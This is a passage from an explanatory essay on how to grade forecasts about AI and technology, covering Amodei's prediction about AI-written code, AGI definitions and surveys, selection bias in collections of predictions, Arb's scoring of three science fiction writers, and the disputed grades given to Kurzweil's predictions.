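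| Measure and threshold | 90 percent | At least 90 percent of the lines merged over 30 days, leaving out code generated to train models |
| Date | Three to six months | By 10 September 2025 |
| Probability | "I think" | 65 percent |
| Source | None | An Anthropic figure, published with its counting method |
| Unclear cases | None | A line that a person rewrites counts as human; if Anthropic publishes nothing by the end of 2025, a named outsider makes an estimate |

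The 65 percent comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which interpreted "three to six months" as a 50 percent chance by about four and a half months. In the same talk, Amodei gave "70 or 80 percent" as his confidence in a much broader forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years.

The forecast probably missed even on the charitable reading, which limits it to Anthropic. A little over seven months after the talk, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI was writing about 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but about 50 percent across the company. With a stated probability of 65 percent, the squared gap for this miss is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent. Redwood expected Anthropic to reach the threshold 9 to 15 months after the talk, so on this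 reading Amodei was too early by months rather than years. Redwood based its estimates on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, because the company had not published a precise figure.

The verdict could change if the count included all code of any use, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Redwood thought AI's share of this code was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50, though hard to measure.

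However, Amodei did not mention Anthropic in the prediction, and most people would take "the code" to mean code in general. The forecast was clearly wrong for the industry as a whole. In April 2025 Google's chief executive said AI had suggested well over 30 percent of the company's new code, and most employers were not ahead of Google. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, also marks the prediction as missed. Nobody counts all the world's code, but the shortfall was too large for an exact figure to matter much.

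A reader worried about programmers' jobs may care more about the share of the work than the share of the lines. Suppose that writing code takes up half of an engineer's time. If AI writes 90 percent of the code and nobody has to check it, the engineer saves 45 percent of their time and can get about 1.8 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.55). Redwood also guessed that the gain would be less than double, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In practice, people do have to check the code. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review became the bottleneck. The forecast was furthest from the truth when read as a claim about the share of the work, but it would be unfair to hold Amodei to that reading, since he had said that people would still do the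 design.

Amodei's own verdict on the prediction varied. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, a range in which only the top figure met the prediction. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". A written criterion in March for judging the prediction would have prevented most of this argument.

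### Why AGI has so many dates

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this is different from saying that OpenAI had measured AGI and that Astra had passed. Even someone who knew everything about Astra would have to ask what Brockman meant by AGI before they could say whether he was right.

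Precise definitions don't remove the difficulty, as the largest survey on the subject shows. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when labour would be fully automated, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the averaged answers, the probability reached 50 percent in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

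This 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, or come close. The researchers were randomly assigned their question, so the gap is unlikely to be due to who answered. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but mention two differences between the questions. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may lead people to give a later date.

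*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the gap, but both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

How the survey asks for a date also matters. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, such as 50 percent, and the other half estimated the probability within a given number of years. For machines that beat people at every task, the first method put a 50 percent chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The date for all tasks had moved by 13 years since the previous survey in 2022, after a year of rapid progress in AI that included the release of ChatGPT. Asking about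 occupations instead of tasks changed the date by about five times as much.

Most people who know of the survey have probably heard only the earlier date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the result for tasks had been reported far more widely than the one for occupations. He combined the two and got a median of 2073, though part of the change came from using medians instead of averages, and he had little confidence in that choice. He would rather people quoted a range, with a 20 percent chance by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103.

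The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that a different panel gave in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it exists.

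The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier short-range tournaments, said 2047. Anyone who quotes "AGI by 2050" from this survey leaves out the condition that it happens at all. With that included, the experts' overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent (80 percent of an even chance), and their other answers suggest that it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers. The panel's definition also leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet than "every task". Its date is still no earlier than the one from 2023, so definitions explain only part of the disagreement.

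Sarma and colleagues recommend asking which of three stages a forecast is about. Capability means a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment means people have built the system into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the system measurably affects areas such as productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, the productivity gains took another two to four decades to appear. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

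Graders can mix up these stages too. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists", and that people should stop training new ones. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. Grading by employment is defensible, since Hinton's advice made sense only if the jobs were going to disappear. But his claim that deep learning would do better than radiologists was about capability, and it could have been right even though the number of radiologists grew.

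### When the criterion misses the point

A narrow criterion is easier to check, but it may not capture what the forecaster or the reader cared about. Metaculus has two well-known questions on general AI, both with detailed criteria. In late 2025, the estimate for "weakly general" AI was October 2027. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded an estimate of September 2032 for the stronger version. Sarma and colleagues think forecasting platforms probably get earlier dates than expert surveys because the platforms have to choose narrow, verifiable targets.

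A system might meet the criteria without being what people had in mind. The stronger question requires, among other things, a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to catch it out using text, images and audio. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that settles the Metaculus question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. The creator suspected that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might still qualify. Traders put the chance of a shortfall at 76 percent, but they are few and bet play money.

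The weaker question illustrates the reverse. The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) opened it, as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, when language models could do far less. By February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of its four tests as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026): an easy Turing test, a test of understanding pronouns and a good score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The remaining test was an old Atari game. Someone who wanted to know when AI would become useful for a broad range of tasks could reasonably say that it already had, even though the question was still open because the Atari test had not been met.

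Mollick's count was generous because it credited the three tests to three different models, and the question requires a single system. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the game and the single-system requirement. This was a sensible bet, but it was based more on the question's detailed requirements than on a view of AI's abilities.

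One remedy is to let people who understand the point of the question decide whether the prediction came true. The Manifold market on the Mathematical Olympiad resolves to yes if either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two AI researchers who had disagreed about it, acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. That works over a few years, but the judges of a forecast about 2055 may have died or lost interest by then.

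A panel that replaces its members can last longer, but then the forecast is about what the panel will say, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what percentage of them would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out the mistake. An expert certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid progress" would give no chance to a majority choosing it.

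For long-range forecasts, it is safer to use several criteria, each with its own probability, than to rely on one. A forecast of AGI by 2040 could have separate entries for performance on a set of office tasks, the share of companies using such systems for that work, and employment in those occupations. The forecaster can also state what the criteria are meant to capture, so that whoever grades the forecast in 2040 has guidance if one of the measures no longer exists.

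## Choosing which past predictions to count

Once a prediction has a date and resolution criteria, a reader can compare it with older predictions, but the result depends heavily on which older ones they pick. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States was about to suffer a housing bust and a nasty recession. He was right, and it made him famous. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) lists some of his later predictions. He expected oil to stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year just under $80. He also expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115. Readers who know only the 2006 prediction will think far better of Roubini's forecasting than readers who know only the later ones. Keohane chose the later ones because they were wrong, so they don't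 reveal Roubini's hit rate either.

A forecaster can also collect successes by making many predictions. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right has 20 successes to advertise, and hardly anybody will look up the other 480.

Lists of famous blunders make forecasters look less accurate than they were. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes a Boeing engineer who said of a plane that held ten people that nobody would ever build a bigger one. The remark doesn't show how well aircraft engineers of the time could predict, because nobody collects their sensible remarks. Even a forecaster who is right 95 percent of the time will make 25 mistakes in 500 predictions, enough to fill such a list.

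### Why a spectacular success can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a mathematical model of forecasting, then compared it with two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional economists.

Suppose that inflation averages 2 percent, and a forecaster sees a hint that it will reach 6 percent next year. If the errors in such hints are typically as large as the swings in inflation itself, the best forecast is halfway between, at 4 percent. A forecaster who fully trusts every hint predicts 6 percent. In the rare year when inflation reaches 6 percent, this forecaster gets the press coverage, but over many years their average squared error is twice that of a colleague who goes halfway. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*,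 Fang says such forecasters "overreact to signals".

Denrell and Fang used forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation from the Wall Street Journal's twice-yearly survey of about 50 economists, covering July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with the most correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst record.

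One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, ran a bank in California. After visiting a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, he decided that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation in 2005. He came first in that year's ranking. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two rankings.

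This evidence covers one group of economists making short-range forecasts over three years, so it may not apply to thirty-year forecasts about technology. It also doesn't show that bold predictions are usually foolish. Someone who knows more than their colleagues will sometimes make extreme forecasts too, and only their full record can distinguish them from someone who overreacts.

Denrell told Warwick that even two successful bold predictions are more likely a fluke than a sign of skill. Whether that is true depends on how many predictions the person made. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of coming true by luck, someone who made only two would get both right once in 400 times. Someone who made forty would get two right on average just by guessing. With long-range predictions about technology, people usually hear about the two successes and don't know whether the person made thirty-eight other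 predictions.

Even a complete list of someone's forecasts can mislead if the grader looks only at certain events. If graders count only recession years, someone who predicts a recession every year gets a perfect score. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, and Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) study it for extreme events in fields such as weather and economics. Asking who foresaw the present AI boom has the same problem because it leaves out the years when others predicted a boom that never came.

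### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. They used predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

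Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. When a predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and when they gave a year by which they thought the chance was 50 percent, he used that year. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that under the midpoint rule, "AI will come in about 100 years" and "AI will come within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

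Armstrong and Sotala found some truth in the joke. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 other predictions (39 percent). No other range was as popular, but about two thirds of all the predictions fell outside it. They also tested a theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of it, so the theory looks wrong.

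Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and also like 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts was a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala agreed after Grace (2016) described the problem in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Grace noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and four other people, including Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts.

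AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, had sorted the forecasters by what they worked on. When Armstrong counted how far ahead each group put AI, the groups turned out to differ a good deal:

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
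| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages come from very few people. AI Impacts counted only 13 AGI researchers in its edited version of the data, so 54 percent is probably about seven of them. The corrected figures show that the groups made different predictions, but not which group was more accurate.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Someone who said in 1970 that AI was 20 years away had been proved wrong by 1990, while someone who said 60 years could not yet be proved wrong in 2012. Any collection of failed predictions will therefore contain mostly short-range ones, however good the forecasters were, and a grader can't fairly compare it with a collection of all predictions.

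A fairer comparison is between predictions made before and after 2000. AI Impacts found that both sets of predictions put AI a very similar number of years ahead. The forecasters may have ignored what happened in between, or they may have believed that AI has the same chance of arriving each year, in which case it would be reasonable to expect the same wait in 2010 as in 1990. The test is also weak because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

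The most serious problem is that the forecasters chose themselves. All six predictions in the collection from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. Yet when Donald Michie polled 63 people working in or near AI in 1973, their answers were much more cautious. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Sotala, reports that 17 expected adult-level AI within 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50. Michie doesn't seem to have offered any option between 20 and 50 years, which may have pushed some answers later. Even so, a reader who had only the six public statements would badly misjudge what the field believed.

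AI Impacts compared later surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people, and found the surveys gave dates about a decade later. People with exciting views are probably more likely to publish them, and may also be more likely to join the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the typical AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the typical AI researcher outside AGI. But AGI researchers might instead know more about the subject, and we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

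Recent forecasts don't fit the twenty-year pattern, though writers still cite it, as Sarma and colleagues did in April 2026 with a warning that it came from a small dataset. If AI were always predicted to be twenty years away, the predicted date would move one year later every year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI went from 50 years away in 2020 to seven years away (2033) in February 2026. FutureSearch tracked several well-known forecasters and found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Many then moved them later, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These forecasters seem to be responding to news, though their forecasts could still be wrong.

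The median date in the old collection was 2030. That is now close to the Metaculus forecast, though in 2012 it may have looked like typical optimism from people with something to sell. The collection is evidence that people who publish dates are more optimistic than their colleagues, but it is too early to tell whether they were too optimistic.

### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky tried to avoid these problems in 2022, when he answered Cowen's challenge about past thinkers. He wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI and had thought about them reasonably hard, but who weren't famous for having been right. He remembered hearing of a "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction and looked up their names, which were Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He then commissioned Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy,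 to grade the three writers' nonfiction, and Arb ignored the stories that had made the writers famous.

This is a much better way to choose than picking people whose predictions one happens to remember. It isn't perfect, because Karnofsky first glanced at some of the three writers' predictions to see if they were relevant, though he says he didn't check anyone else this way and then discard them. The label may also introduce some survivorship bias, since a writer whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous was perhaps less likely to be counted as one of the three greats.

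Arb gathered 475 digital files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. The other two thirds might give a different result if, for instance, people are more likely to digitise books that have aged well. Arb then searched the files for predictions, both with software and by hand, and hired contractors to help score the hundreds it found. The whole project took about eight weeks.

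The scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also separated predictions about what technology could do from those about its effects on the economy or culture, and rated difficulty from 1 to 5:

1. Already generally known
2. The consensus among experts
3. Speculative, but in line with a trend
4. Beyond the trend, or oddly detailed
5. Prescient, with no trend to go on

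Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally assumed the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table below covers predictions with horizons of 30 years or more. The counts and the first hit rate come from Karnofsky. In the second hit rate, every ambiguous case or near miss counts as a failure. "Hard" means a difficulty of 4 or 5, and "strictest" means hard, about technology alone, and with a definite date.

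| Author and set | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate leaving these out | Hit rate counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov, technology | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Asimov, hard | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% | 36% |
| Asimov, strictest | 5 | 1 | 4 | 83% | 50% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke, technology | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
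| Clarke, hard | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| Clarke, strictest | 6 | 5 | 2 | 55% | 46% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein, technology | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |
| Heinlein, hard | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 6% |
| Heinlein, strictest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Asimov's 83 percent is the most impressive figure here but also the least reliable, because it rests on six predictions and falls to 50 percent if the four excluded predictions count as misses. For the full sets, the choice makes less difference, from about 3 percentage points for Heinlein to 9 for Asimov. A fair figure probably lies between the two columns, because the published counts combine near misses, which should count as misses, with ambiguous predictions, which may be neither right nor wrong.

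Karnofsky judged the record "fine" overall, but thought Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad. Clarke had a slightly higher hit rate than Asimov, including on the hard predictions, but Karnofsky found Clarke's successes less impressive because many of them amounted to saying that progress would not be too exciting. In 1950, for example, Clarke correctly predicted that the first craft to survey other planets would be unmanned and would not try to land. The difficulty ratings were supposed to account for this, so Karnofsky was partly overruling them. In 1964, Clarke predicted that within perhaps fifty years people could do business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb lowered the difficulty rating of this prediction to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed with that too.

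Karnofsky argues that current AI forecasts deserve more trust than these. The three writers mostly made offhand guesses, whereas AI forecasters have run large surveys, spent thousands of hours on reports and practised assigning probabilities to their beliefs. That is plausible, although practice with probabilities won't help much if the evidence behind them is poor. He adds that even if AI forecasts were only as good as Heinlein's, they would still justify taking seriously the idea that this could be the most important century. If so, hardly any result could have changed his mind, and his case depends more on the stakes than on the track record.

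A stricter grader would object that some of the passages Arb marked as clearly right could hardly have been wrong. One is a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. Another is a prediction that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity, and a third is that the effects of pollution will become more apparent. If a fifth of Clarke's 129 successes were of this kind and a grader excluded them, his hit rate, counting near misses as failures, would drop from 40 to 34 percent.

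Some of Arb's other marks were arguably too harsh. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Arb marked this wrong because, in context, he seemed to mean travel for ordinary people, but read by itself, the sentence came true with Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961. Arb published all its scores and offered $5 for each cell a critic got it to change, so people can dispute particular cases.

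Because the predictions are loosely worded, their hit rates support only limited conclusions, whoever grades them. Arb remarked that hardly any named both a year and a measurable threshold. A hit rate of 40 or 45 percent on such predictions therefore can't be compared with a hit rate on forecasts such as "AI will write 90 percent of Anthropic's code by September", which can fail by a few percentage points or a few weeks. The 40 or 45 percent rate is better evidence that thoughtful people can foresee something about technology thirty years ahead than that any particular forecast about AI deserves trust.

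### Using language models to collect predictions

Grading three authors took eight weeks, and a grader who could do it with less work could include many more authors. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, tested whether language models could find and score the predictions in one article Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star. The test used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1.

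Arb had found 14 technology predictions in the article. In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model found 15, which matched 10 of Arb's. Some of its predictions were more specific than Arb's, so two or more could match the same one. It gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb did. It missed the other four, which were about birth rates, policies to reduce them, a space station and a return to the moon. Spicer suspected that it had left out the first two as unrelated to technology and merged the others with similar predictions about space.

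The agreement is encouraging, but Spicer had adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so a new article would have been a fairer test. The number of predictions found also varied between runs, from 6 to 17 with GPT-4o and from 12 to 17 with o1, though current models may well be more consistent. Spicer did not try to automate collecting the texts, which had taken Arb about five of its eight weeks.

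Recent training text includes how the future turned out, so a model trained on it might be quicker to classify a vague sentence as a prediction if it came true. This problem also affects human readers, and better models will not remove it. A model could match Arb's choices and still have this bias, because Arb's readers knew the outcomes too.

### Fixing the sample in advance

The safest rule is to choose the source and write down what will count as a prediction before looking at any outcomes. Suppose someone wants to know how far to trust magazine predictions about AI. They could take every issue of one magazine from 1995 to 2005 and include each sentence that says AI will do something by a stated year no later than 2025. They would decide beforehand whether "may well" counts as a prediction and how to treat near misses. The date limit ensures that every prediction's deadline has passed,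 so short-range predictions don't dominate the failures as they did in the AI collection.

Graders also need a rule for repeated and contradictory predictions. Heinlein wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it. A grader who counts only the first one they find could record either a success or a failure. Counting both records one of each, which fairly reflects what Heinlein told his readers.

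## Grading vague predictions: Ray Kurzweil and other futurists

People checking the same forecaster can disagree widely about how many of the forecasts came true. Ray Kurzweil is the clearest case. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in detail, and people have since scored his predictions anywhere from 7 to 94 percent correct.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions twice. Early in 2010 he told a blogger that he had made 108 predictions in the book, of which 89 were "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", according to a critical article in IEEE Spectrum by the science journalist John Rennie, *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Stuart Armstrong, who had studied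 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, sought grades from other people. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports the verdicts of nine volunteers and of a separate group from a website called Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers grade 105 predictions for 2019. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions taken from Wikipedia.

| Graders | What they graded | Fully right | Fully or mostly right |
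|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 predictions | 82% | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 78% | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | 27% | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | The same, less one | Not given | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 predictions for 2019 | 12% | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 predictions, 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 11% |

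Luu's 11 percent includes three extra borderline predictions. The figures for Armstrong's volunteers are shares of all the ratings they gave, not of the predictions.

### Which list, and how strict a reading

Kurzweil's 86 percent and Luu's 7 percent come from different lists. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86 percent in an article and linked to Wikipedia's list as support. Luu graded that list as it stood when the article appeared. It starts with a voice-activated typewriter due in 1985 and includes many predictions for 2019, which Kurzweil could not have graded in 2010. So Luu showed that the list didn't support Diamandis's claim, but not that Kurzweil had misgraded his 147 predictions for 2009.

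Even for a single year, the number of predictions depends on how the grader divides the text. Armstrong found 63 paragraphs of predictions in Kurzweil's chapter on 2009, and later split them into 172 statements. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true. That gives the passage a score of 50 percent, but it would be a miss if graded as a single prediction. Dividing the text finely can also lower a forecaster's score, since four statements that depend on one failed technology count as four misses instead of one.

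How strictly the grader reads the words matters even more. Suppose that a strict rule requires every part of a prediction to be true, in the ordinary sense of the words, by the end of 2009. A lenient rule accepts the main part, counts any product on sale, and allows a delay of up to three years. Here is how three of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 do:

| Prediction | What happened | Strict | Lenient |
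|---|---|---|---|
| A top supercomputer performs 20 quadrillion calculations a second | IBM's Sequoia reached this in 2012 | Wrong | Right |
| Computers with sharp screens range from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books | Book-sized computers and tiny music players were on sale, but not computer rings with sharp screens | Wrong | Right |
| People commonly use telephones that translate speech | A Spanish–English phone app came out in October 2009 | Wrong | Right |

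On the same facts, the score is zero out of three under one rule and three out of three under the other. Kurzweil defended all three predictions. Luu rejected Wikipedia's versions of the predictions about rings and telephones. On the rings prediction, he wrote that only the book-sized computers existed and that the sentence said "and", not "or". He thought translation by phone still worked poorly in 2022.

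A prediction can be read so loosely that it was already true when it was made. In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and in our surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. Rennie pointed out that if Kurzweil only meant that phones and other small devices would take over some of a computer's jobs, this had already happened, and some of the audience probably had such a device in their pockets. Anyone who reads a prediction generously should therefore check whether that reading was already true on the day of the prediction.

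Kurzweil also marked as correct his prediction that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". One of his illustrations is a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, but few readers in 1999 would have said that a phone in a pocket was embedded in the jacket. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong tried to prevent this sort of grading by telling his 2013 volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have imagined, and whether that reader could have made a profit by believing the prediction. He also told them not to give ambiguous predictions the benefit of the doubt and not to penalize trivial ones, so "computers will get faster" would count as true.

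Strict graders can also apply their standards inconsistently. Luu accepted the prediction that people could give their computers spoken commands by 2009 because it was technically true, though he thought it false in spirit. But he rejected the prediction that "virtual artists" would emerge in all the arts by 2019, saying it was perhaps technically true but not close in spirit.

### When a prediction comes true late

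Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions that he expected to come true within a few years of the deadline. He argued that the book made its predictions by decade. He also argued that his critics had said he would be off by decades or centuries, not just a few years, or that the predictions would never come true. His best-known forecast is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. He wrote that if one passes in 2033, his vision of the future will still have been essentially correct.

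That is a fair reply to someone who says "never", but it doesn't much help someone who has to plan. Kurzweil says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. Rennie observed that a company that relied on Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or speech translation could have been in trouble.

Kurzweil's supercomputer prediction shows how the same error can look large or small. Late in 2010, a year after the deadline, the fastest machine in the world was nearly eight times too slow. One critic called the prediction "laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. If speed doubles roughly every year, an eightfold shortfall is the same error as a three-year delay, because eight is three doublings. A delay is easier to judge as a share of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast that takes thirteen years has run over by 30 percent, whereas a delay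 from 2029 to 2033 would add only about 13 percent to a thirty-year forecast.

Armstrong's two groups of volunteers had different rules about dates. The 2013 group accepted any prediction that had come true by 2011, because Armstrong thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) required volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the pandemic. Excluding the pandemic mattered because Kurzweil had predicted that students would mostly learn remotely. One commenter said it hurt these predictions that they named 2019 instead of 2020, and another replied that Kurzweil had described normal life, not an emergency. The stricter date rule may explain some of the fall from 42 to 24 percent, but it is hard to say how much because the prediction horizon had also doubled.

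Several of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 have come true since then. He predicted virtual artists, and computers now produce pictures, songs and stories in enormous quantities. He also expected people to begin forming deep relationships with automated personalities, and a growing number to believe that these were conscious. Both have happened with chatbots. He added that experts would dismiss the idea that any of them could pass the Turing test, but fewer experts would do so today. Other predictions still look wrong. Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but people do most of the driving, and no country has banned them from driving unassisted on its highways. Chips are still made of silicon instead of carbon nanotubes, and few homes have a robot that does more than clean the floor. In 2020 a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* judged that Kurzweil had been much better on software than on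 hardware and biology, and later events fit that judgment.

These cases are hand-picked, so they can't supply a new hit rate. Armstrong suggested grading the list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil's dates are ten years too early, and in 2039, in case things take twice as long as he expects. The score will probably rise each time, because most of these predictions stay true once they have come true. Recording how late each one was would be more informative. A reader could correct Kurzweil's other dates by adding ten years if most of these predictions were about ten years late, but not if the delays ranged from two years to forty.

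At the end of 2026, Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks far more plausible than it did in 1999. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine, then say which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a human character, participants picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Current models are considerably stronger, but a test with hours of questioning, like the one in Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor, is much harder. The Metaculus median for AGI is 2033, the year that Kurzweil said would still make him essentially correct, though the Forecasting Research Institute's experts mostly expected a longer wait.

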